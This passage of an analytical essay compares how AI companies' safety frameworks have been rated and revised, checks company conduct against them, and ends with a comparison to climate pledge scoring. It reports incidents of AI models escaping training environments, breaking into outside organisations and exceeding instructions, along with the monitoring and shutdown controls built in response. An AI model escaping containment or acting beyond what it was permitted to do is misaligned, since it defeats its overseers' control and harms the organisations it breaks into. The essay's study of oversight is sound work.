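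SaferAI's scoring process probably explains much of this. When a company revised its framework, SaferAI rescored the affected criteria and then reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency. This is the right way to compare companies at one date, but it makes comparisons over time less reliable, because a score can change when a rater notices that another company did the same thing better. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed over time, and the governance criteria do match. But the July sheets number the criteria up to 66, one more than in the later study, so the rubric may have changed slightly.

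xAI's score on risk identification rose 17 points, the largest change in the table and larger than any change among the companies that revised nothing. In the later scores, only Meta does better than xAI at modelling how a risk could lead to harm. SaferAI's discussion of the revision doesn't mention this improvement because it covers commitments that weakened. Zhu found nine tightenings and nineteen loosenings in the same revision, so a reader who relied on SaferAI's list would get too bleak a picture.

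Neither revision had a clear effect on the overall scores. DeepMind stayed at 20% and xAI fell by two points, while Anthropic and Meta, two of the three companies that didn't revise their frameworks, each fell by one. Three companies are too few to estimate very precisely how much scores change without a revision.

### SaferAI's other rounds

SaferAI first rated the companies in October 2024, the month Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in mid-2025 than in the first round, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Anthropic's lower score does not necessarily mean that the new policy was weaker.

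But SaferAI had changed what it was scoring. The first round covered everything the companies had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany individual models. SaferAI later narrowed the assessment to frameworks and added criteria, partly because the old system favored companies that publish more. Anthropic and DeepMind publish a lot of safety research, so they could have lost points even if their frameworks had stayed the same. Anthropic's lower score is therefore weak evidence that version 2.0 was a step back.

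The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. That round should be easier to interpret because six of the twelve companies (OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had not published a new version since the previous study. If Anthropic's score fell by six points while those six companies' scores fell by five on average, Anthropic's revision would probably account for very little of its fall.

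### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks. The others include current harms, existential safety and information sharing, so a lawsuit or a bad benchmark result can lower a company's overall grade even if its framework hasn't changed.

The institute has published four editions. According to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Anthropic got a C overall in the first edition and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing. The table covers the three later editions: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July 2025, and the editions from December 2025 and July 2026. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, and so on.

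| Company | Framework grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall score in the same three editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- | 2.64, 2.67, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 2.10, 2.31, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | 1.76, 2.08, 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 1.06, 1.10, 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D | 1.23, 1.17, 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D- | D- | 0.62, 1.12, 0.88 |
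| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 0.37, 1.02, 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | D- | 0.98, 0.87 (last two only) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 (last only) |

These grades do not measure whether revisions tighten or loosen a framework. Anthropic's grade rose steadily, reaching a B- in the first edition after version 3.0 of its framework, which dropped the company's general promise to pause. In that edition, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it.

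The grade and the criticism don't strictly contradict each other. Reviewers also praised Anthropic's detailed definitions and threat models, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its provision for outside reviews of Risk Reports. They could reasonably have thought the framework had improved in most respects and worsened in one very important one. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewer who objected to the retreat gave Anthropic a lower grade because of it.

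People who read only the grades will therefore get a different impression from those who read the report. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, which Axios reported under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet two of the four companies got a higher framework grade than in December, one got the same grade, and only DeepMind got a lower one.

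DeepMind's grades are the hardest to reconcile with the texts. They rose from D+ to C+ after version 3.0, even though SaferAI marked that version down and Zhu found about three loosenings in it for every tightening. They then fell to C after version 3.1, which had the clearest majority of tightenings of any revision in Zhu's count.

Part of the rise may come from the evidence the Future of Life Institute compiled. Its sheet for the December edition lists version 3.0 as DeepMind's current framework, but the entry on decision-making and oversight still describes the three named councils, with a note that they came from version 2.0. A reviewer who relied on the sheet could easily have given DeepMind credit for them.

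The other leading companies also got better grades in December without revising their frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic each went from a C to a C+. The July score sheets gave percentages on SaferAI's criteria, while the December sheet described each company's provisions in words and compared them with the EU Code of Practice. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also announced that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. Either change could have made reviewers more generous.

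The panel matters too. Seven experts took part in the 2026 edition, one of them new, and each could decide how much weight to give the different indicators. Suppose six reviewers give a company a C+ (2.3) and the new one gives it a D (1.0). The average is

(6 × 2.3 + 1.0) ÷ 7 = 2.11

which is a C. So one new reviewer could be enough to produce a fall like DeepMind's. Not every expert grades every domain, and in a smaller group each opinion counts for more.

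The grade for safety frameworks also depends on things other than the frameworks themselves. Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- in 2026 without publishing a framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. xAI, which has published five versions of its framework, got a D, one step higher.

The overall grades are even less useful for judging revisions. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the institute's table, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, although it never had a framework. Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because only 0.07 points had separated those places. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh is more substantial, but it came mostly from other domains, and xAI had also stopped answering the survey.

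### Scoring disclosure

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes a different kind of series, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies reveal about their models. Editions appeared in October 2023, May 2024 and 2025. The researchers award points for specific disclosures. For example, the center's *Anthropic Transparency Report* has an indicator for disclosing the name of a company's web crawler and how websites can opt out of it. The researchers gave Anthropic a zero on the indicator for users' data in training.

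Narrow questions like these leave graders less discretion than a letter grade for a whole domain does. But a disclosure score can't distinguish a strict promise from a lax one. A company that announced it would never pause would be more transparent than one with a firm but private plan to pause. A transparency index should reward documents like Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0, whatever one thinks of the decision it explains. Comparing two editions of the index can help show whether outsiders are getting more information, as long as the comparison uses only indicators and companies that appear in both.

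### What each series held fixed

None of the comparisons between SaferAI's rounds or between editions of the AI Safety Index kept everything but the frameworks constant.

| Comparison | Stayed the same | Changed, apart from the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 to mid-2025 | The organisation | The documents it scored and the list of criteria |
| SaferAI, mid-2025 to the later study | The restriction to frameworks and the governance criteria | Apparently, how strictly it applied some criteria |
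| AI Safety Index, July to December 2025 | The six domains | The evidence sheets, the survey responses and the number of companies, from seven to eight |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 to July 2026 | The four framework indicators and most of the panel | One reviewer, two new indicators for current harms, xAI's missing survey and the number of companies, from eight to nine |

Adding a company changes the rankings, but it shouldn't affect the other companies' grades, because the institute asks reviewers to use absolute standards. Reviewers' expectations are harder to hold fixed. By 2026, reviewers knew that models could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. They may have wanted more from a framework than they did a year earlier, so a company that changed nothing could deserve a lower grade.

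Raters could solve most of these problems by rescoring the old version whenever they score a new one and publishing both scores. The same people would score both versions in one sitting, using the same rubric and without being told which version came first. This would take more work than grading only the current text, but far less than tracing every commitment.

### Levels, and the losses a rubric misses

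The ratings are much better at comparing companies than at tracking revisions. Both SaferAI and the institute put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of xAI, and those gaps are several times larger than the drift in SaferAI's scores. Tracing can't show how companies compare. Anthropic loosened most of the commitments it changed, while Meta tightened slightly more than it loosened, yet the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B- and Meta's a C-.

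Rankings in the middle are less reliable. SaferAI puts Meta one point above DeepMind, while the institute ranks DeepMind clearly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only the commitments in a framework, and that Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models. The institute also considers other evidence.

The ratings also agree with close readings about some weaknesses. SaferAI and the institute both criticise rules that let a company do less when its competitors are careless, and SaferAI lowered DeepMind's score for adding one. A careful rescoring with SaferAI's rubric should also take points away for some of the numbers that companies have since removed, because SaferAI gave Anthropic 100% and Naver 90% for testing schedules that both later dropped.

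Other losses would not affect a framework's score, because SaferAI checks whether the framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well with a threshold that is too high to catch dangerous models in time. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research so that progress probably had to speed up more before the duties applied. A criterion that only requires a threshold would give the same score before and after this change.

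A rater can also notice that a commitment was weakened and barely lower the score for it. SaferAI lowered DeepMind's score for weakening its promise to update safety cases, but still gave it 50% for monitoring its safeguards. SaferAI quoted the new sentence as the most explicit reference to such monitoring in any framework. The weakened promise was still good compared with what other companies had written.

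Promises to pause are the most important example. SaferAI discusses them under risk analysis, where Anthropic scored only 21% even with its old promise in place. Suppose SaferAI rescored Anthropic after version 3.0, gave it nothing at all for risk analysis, and left the other three dimensions alone. The overall score would be

(26 + 0 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 29%

Anthropic would drop from 34% to 29% and from first place to second, ahead of G42 at 24%. It would probably keep some of those five points, so losing the pause would lower its score by less, and a modest improvement in governance could make up the difference.

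## Whether company conduct followed the text

Ratings and line-by-line tracing are both based on documents. A company could score well while ignoring its framework, or lose points for a vaguer promise while its staff became more careful. To check whether conduct followed the text, researchers have to compare each revision with what the company did around the same time.

Conduct counts here as stricter if the company adds precautions, and as looser if it drops precautions or does something it had promised not to do. Text and conduct can each become stricter or looser, which gives four combinations. The table has a third row, for unchanged text, because OpenAI has not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025.

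| | Conduct became stricter | Conduct became looser |
|---|---|---|
| **Text became looser** | Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, then activated its level 3 safeguards; it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, then delayed training and releases | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for level 4 before reaching level 3, then released a level 3 model without them |
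| **Text became stricter** | Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, then published them and gave METR access to internal data | No clean example |
| **Text stayed the same** | OpenAI paused training and held back a model in 2026 | xAI missed its own deadline for a revised framework |

The closest case to the empty cell, stricter text with looser conduct, also involves Anthropic. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. But the Trust's power covers reviews of Risk Reports, not tests of individual models, so the stricter text and the looser conduct concern different things.

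### The level 3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its level 3 safeguards switched on for the first time. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make something like COVID.

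Anthropic's policy required the safeguards because the company could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. There had been no public disaster to force the company to act. This is the best evidence among these episodes that a framework changed what a company did.

Anthropic revised its security standard eight days before the release to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, which makes the release weaker evidence that the company followed its framework. If Anthropic already met the old standard, the edit made no practical difference. Otherwise, the old text would have required interim measures or a pause, and Anthropic avoided both by changing the wording. Outsiders can't tell from the release which is true, though Anthropic's staff presumably know.

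With the same release, Anthropic also went against its 2023 promise to define the tests for level 4 before reaching level 3. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4, but Obsolete replied that these lacked the detailed evaluations in the original promise. The release was therefore stricter than the company's earlier practice in one respect and looser than its earlier promise in another, so conduct is as hard to combine into one verdict as text.

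### OpenAI in 2026

The table lists the main acts of restraint by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The last column is a judgement based on timing and what the companies said.

| Act | Did the framework require it? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses about two weeks of reinforcement learning, August | No rule appears to have required it | The Hugging Face break-in, along with Astra's abilities |
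| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls below a new security standard, August | Yes for a model at the Critical level, which OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed | The framework and the break-in |
| OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level, 1 September | Yes, once its tests supported that conclusion | The framework |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days, September | No rule appears to have required it | Another escape |
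| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Arguably | Unauthorised behaviour in the model |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer | No, but permitted | Break-ins by its own models |
| Anthropic declares its research threshold met, 10 November | It had to assess this | The policy and the duties of a company selling shares |
| Anthropic delays training and general releases, 30 November | Apparently not, but permitted | Unclear |

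Astra's designation is the clearest case of OpenAI following its *Preparedness Framework*, because the framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. In August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. It then paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This went slightly beyond the rule, because the assessment was still preliminary. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

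The pause was still disrupting work later in August, when OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads were on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* describes Astra as the first model to trigger safeguards that had until then been theoretical.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical designation. If that run involved a model at the Critical level, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards first, and it was responsible for deciding whether they were adequate.

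The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to credit to the framework. The model that broke into Hugging Face wasn't Astra, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that takes effect only when a developer recognises a dangerous ability gives no protection when the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That may well be true of the security work on Astra, but it is less convincing for the monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory a month after an unmonitored model escaped.

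That monitoring did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. OpenAI also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Constantin reports that the monitoring announced in August is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, so most of the delay in stopping a model would probably come from noticing the problem.

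OpenAI then halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Whether the framework required the halt depends on how one reads it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the areas with binding thresholds, and includes long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among the areas OpenAI is still researching. A tendency to exceed instructions fits the research areas better. However, a model with Astra's hacking skills that exceeds its instructions might fail the requirement to minimise cyber risk before release.

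OpenAI didn't hold back the whole line of models for long. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, links to a report from 17 November that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may have fixed the problem in seven weeks, but an outsider would have to compare test results for the two models to know.

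The day after that launch, OpenAI described its new practices. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and requires safety cases. These are substantial precautions, but OpenAI announced them in a blog post, so it could drop them without revising its framework. The wording on oversight is also weak. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and "may" would be at the same level as "could" and "consider" on Zhu's scale.

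In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, which explains how its practices fit California and EU law. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that this framework includes practices that go beyond those laws. OpenAI could therefore write a stricter practice into either document, or into neither, as in November.

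### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's restraint also followed an incident. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Version 3.4 of its policy allows such pauses but doesn't appear to have required this one.

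Anthropic's decision about its research threshold is closer to a test of the text. According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a day before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic's own wording is milder. In the prospectus amendment of 10 November, quoted by Zinner, the company says it has determined that it met the threshold and is "evaluating the implications". It promises further reports but doesn't announce a new safeguard or a halt.

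The policy's plans for this stage, such as using AI to look for insider threats, are mostly goals with target dates, so declaring the threshold met did not by itself stop anything. A company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about such a development, and those reasons may explain the statement's timing better than the policy does.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold shortly before the assessment that preceded this decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a new threshold for automated research among the rule changes since the previous report. The new wording took effect on 8 July, and the report covered events up to 15 July. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the report's figures, just under the required factor of 2. If that factor is relative to the new baseline, and the new baseline is *r* times as fast as the old one, Anthropic had already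 crossed the old threshold when

1.97 × *r* ≥ 2

so *r* needed to be only about 1.02. Switching from an average pace to the fastest sustained one could easily have made that difference. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the new baseline. Still, as in May 2025, it revised a standard about a week before the date on which the standard mattered.

The most important act was the pause in general releases, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

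Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Eadicicco. This looks like a real tightening. Anthropic's archive shows that, until October, its roadmap included a goal under which the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a model before its alignment audit was complete. Staff can easily check the new rule by comparing two dates, but it would do little if the 14 days passed without anyone finishing the audit.

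The policy does not appear to have required the delay. Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, and Amodei calls the company's actions voluntary and unilateral, saying that no security incident or specific concern prompted them. The policy could still have influenced the decision, since the company had declared its research threshold met less than three weeks earlier.

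Public pressure is the other obvious explanation for the delay. METR published its findings on Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute released a statement condemning the company for trying to build AI that can improve itself. Its signatories included Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI. The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Outsiders cannot separate these influences, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, before most of them.

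The delay also weakens the argument about competitors that Anthropic gave in February for dropping its old promise. In November, Anthropic delayed on its own shortly after OpenAI had released a new model, which shows that acting alone wasn't always futile or too damaging to accept. The argument is still compatible with the delay, because a company might accept a six-week delay but not a pause with no end date.

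### Lapses and kept promises

The fullest attempt to measure whether AI companies kept voluntary commitments concerns their 2023 promises to the White House, not their safety frameworks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies got zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

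(16 × 17) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

A zero on this rubric means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company with excellent security and nothing published about it would get the same score as one that left its weights unprotected. Companies also have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The study therefore measures the compliance that public evidence can show, and actual compliance is at least that high if the disclosures are honest. Because the study assessed compliance only once, it can't show whether companies became more or less faithful to their frameworks as they revised them.

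Missed deadlines are easier to verify. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the new version in August. One of the White House commitments was to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card describing its safety tests about three weeks later. Whether Google was late depends on whether making an "experimental" model public counts as a release. If it doesn't, a company can delay its duty to report by labeling a model experimental.

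More serious lapses have usually come to light because someone outside the company noticed them or the company disclosed them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Anthropic found its models' break-ins in its own records, and also disclosed its eleven-month gap in safeguards against bioweapons. Counting known lapses would therefore penalise companies that search their records and publish what they find. A developer may have no reported lapses because it was careful or because it didn't look for any.

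### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether a company published a report on time or released a model, but some claims are harder for them to verify. These include Anthropic's claims that it would have started pretraining in November and that its staff now wait 14 days before using a new model for research, and OpenAI's claim that it monitors all internal uses with tools. Employees could confirm these claims, as could auditors with access to training logs.

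According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its researchers. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the research threshold, even though they posed a low risk of catastrophe. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from the public report alone. Anthropic's policy didn't require it to allow this investigation, so here the company did more than its text committed it to.

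Readers still have to take much of METR's analysis on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing about the cause of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't explain why a second independent evaluator couldn't see it privately.

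Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are getting useful access but less than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This limits what evaluators can confirm about the pauses, because the details of training runs are among a company's most valuable secrets.

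### What restraint after an incident shows

A company that pauses after a public scandal may do so because it cares about safety or because the scandal has made pausing the least damaging option. A company with either motive would probably pause, so we can infer little about its motive from the pause.

A small calculation shows how little. Suppose we think it equally likely that a company is committed, meaning that it would hold back a dangerous model at serious cost, or opportunistic, meaning that it holds back only when that is cheap. After a break-in, a committed company pauses with a probability of 95% and an opportunistic one with a probability of 80%. If we then see a pause, the probability that the company is committed is

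0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

up from 50%. If rivals are racing ahead and there has been no scandal, the two probabilities might be 60% and 10%. A pause would then raise our estimate to

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

These numbers are invented, but the gap between the results doesn't depend much on the exact values. OpenAI's pauses in August and September belong to the first situation, but a promise to pause is meant for the second.

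Anthropic's November delay falls somewhere in between. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he writes that the setbacks have been costly. But the company had just raised $81 billion, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but there is no sign that investors punished the decision. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. An extension while rivals release better models would be much stronger evidence than the first six weeks.

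### The case for judging conduct

Some people think this attention to wording is misplaced because a promise protects people only if it leads to safeguards such as filters and secure servers. They would give more credit to a company that drops a promise and then delays its most valuable project than to one that keeps strict wording it has never had to obey.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. He thinks critics would do better to ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions, than to complain about a lack of rigour. Practices can also become the basis for law even if no company bound itself to them.

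Amodei defends Anthropic by pointing to its conduct, writing that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a dispute over the details. Amodei's examples include aggressive filtering of biology questions, delaying the Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei's critic Nathan Calvin lists compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the abandoned promise to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. A record of conduct therefore has the same problem as a list of edits, because someone has to choose which items to include and how much each one counts.

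A framework that nobody follows is worthless, but the text is still worth reading alongside a company's conduct, because past conduct doesn't oblige the company to do anything next time. Both the level 3 safeguards and the lockdown of Astra followed thresholds that the companies had written down long before they had models that might cross them. In each case the company acted while it was still unsure, and the written threshold meant it had to deal with that uncertainty. Without the thresholds, staff who wanted to wait would have had to win the argument from scratch, with a finished model ready to launch.

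Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If he is right, outsiders have little to judge Anthropic by except its conduct, much of which they can't see. Amodei's own proposals suggest that he partly accepts this isn't enough. He wants a law that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. That is close to what Anthropic promised to do voluntarily in 2023, except that Anthropic could not release itself from a law.

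## How successive climate pledges have been scored

Climate researchers have long scored what governments promise separately from what they do, which makes climate pledges the closest developed precedent for judging safety frameworks. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. The agreement says each new pledge should go further than the last, so it makes a written rule of the ratchet that some people see in AI frameworks.

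### The progression rule

Under Article 4.3 of the agreement, each country's next pledge will "represent a progression beyond" its current one and "reflect its highest possible ambition". Article 4.11 allows a country to adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Neither article mentions lowering a pledge.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Paris Agreement allows a country to weaken its pledge. C2ES (2017), an American climate policy think tank, concluded that Article 4.11 encourages countries to strengthen their pledges but doesn't legally prohibit weakening them. *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge*, a guest post on the climate news site Carbon Brief, argues the opposite. It contends that a reading like C2ES's would leave "barely a ratchet at all", and that a debatable interpretation of one article shouldn't nullify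 the progression rule.

This objection is strong because Article 4.3 compares a new pledge with the "then current" one. If a country could lower its current pledge whenever it liked, it could halve the pledge one year and comply the next by improving slightly on the lower figure.

Treaty drafters generally use "shall" for duties, but Article 4.3 uses "will", which some lawyers read as an expectation rather than an obligation. Zhu's scale for AI frameworks places "will" at the highest level, alongside "must".

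The International Court of Justice took a demanding view of these provisions in a July 2025 advisory opinion. The Oxford legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani calls the opinion a "robust reframing" of countries' obligations, but thinks their freedom to set their own pledges still dominates and may weaken the opinion's practical effect. *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition* (2025) explains that the legal duty to submit successive pledges first applied in the 2025 round.

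### How scorers compare a new pledge with the old one

Climate Action Tracker, a project run by several research institutes, sorts each climate pledge update into a category. Its analysts recalculate the pledges of about 40 governments and only list the others. The counts below come from the project's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker*.

| Round | Countries that submitted | Best category | Other analysed pledges | Not analysed |
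|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2021 | 128 | 23 stronger | 12 that did not increase ambition | 93 |
| 2022 to November 2024 | 69 | 5 stronger | 37 that did not increase ambition | 27 |
| Pledges for 2035 | 133 | 2 compatible with 1.5°C | 53 | 78 |

The share of analysed pledges that got stronger fell from 66% (23 of 35) to 31% (5 of 16) if the European Union is counted once each time. The unadjusted second count is 5 of 42, or 12%. But 42 is more than the number of governments that the project analyses, so this count must list the EU's 27 members separately, unlike the first. Only five pledges got stronger, so the 27 must be among the other 37. Counting the EU once reduces those 37 to 11.

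The best category in the third round requires a country's targets to be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the agreement's two temperature goals. A country could greatly strengthen a very weak pledge and still miss this category, so the figure of two doesn't show how many countries went further than before.

"Did not increase ambition" also includes pledges that rose only marginally and those that look stronger on paper but won't lead to further cuts, because existing policies already put emissions below the target. There is no separate category for a weaker pledge, so a country that loosens its target counts the same as one that leaves it unchanged.

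The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, makes a more direct comparison in its *STATEMENT* on the UN's 2025 review of new pledges. It reports that the 2035 targets would put emissions about 6% below the same countries' earlier targets for 2030, a fall of only about 1.2% a year. This comparison makes the new pledges look stronger than they are, because a country whose emissions are falling would normally set a lower target for 2035 than for 2030 anyway.

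UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covered 64 countries with about 30% of global emissions. The UN climate secretariat found progression partly in the form of the new pledges, since 89% of the countries now set targets for the whole economy, up from 81%. Wider coverage is worth having, but a target for the whole economy can still be lax.

In its annual Emissions Gap Report, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates what total global emissions would be if countries kept their pledges, then subtracts the level consistent with a temperature goal. The difference is the "emissions gap", measured in billions of tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

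In October 2026, UNEP changed the scenario it measures pledges against. The old 1.5°C scenario assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020, which they hadn't, so UNEP switched to one that starts in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C before it falls. The gap in 2035 is 16 Gt under the new scenario and would have been 25 Gt under the old one, according to *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a copy of the official summary on the blog Desdemona Despair. The change of scenario alone reduced the gap by more than a third. UNEP gave both figures, so readers can separate the effect of the new scenario from that of the pledges.

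### The same percentage and a third more emissions

Brazil's update of December 2020 shows how much a pledge can depend on its baseline. In 2015, Brazil pledged to cut its emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030. In 2020 it kept the 43% but adopted new emissions accounts, which raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 to 2.8 Gt, according to The Brazilian Report, a news site. Brazil later raised the percentage to 50%.

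| Headline | Emissions in 2005 | Calculation | Allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43%, in 2015 | 2.1 Gt | 2.1 × 0.57 | 1.2 Gt |
| 43%, in 2020 | 2.8 Gt | 2.8 × 0.57 | 1.6 Gt |
| 50%, on the 2020 baseline | 2.8 Gt | 2.8 × 0.50 | 1.4 Gt |

Brazil kept the same headline percentage cut when its baseline rose to 2.8 Gt, so it could emit a third more. To keep the limit at 1.2 Gt, it would have had to pledge a 57% cut (1 − 1.2 ÷ 2.8). Even the 50% pledge is looser than the original, because it allows 1.4 Gt.

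The Independent reports that the Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, judged the 50% pledge equivalent to the original one. The two are equivalent only if 2005 emissions were about 2.4 Gt, so the network presumably used another revised figure for that year. The Brazilian Report says the government kept shifting the baseline.

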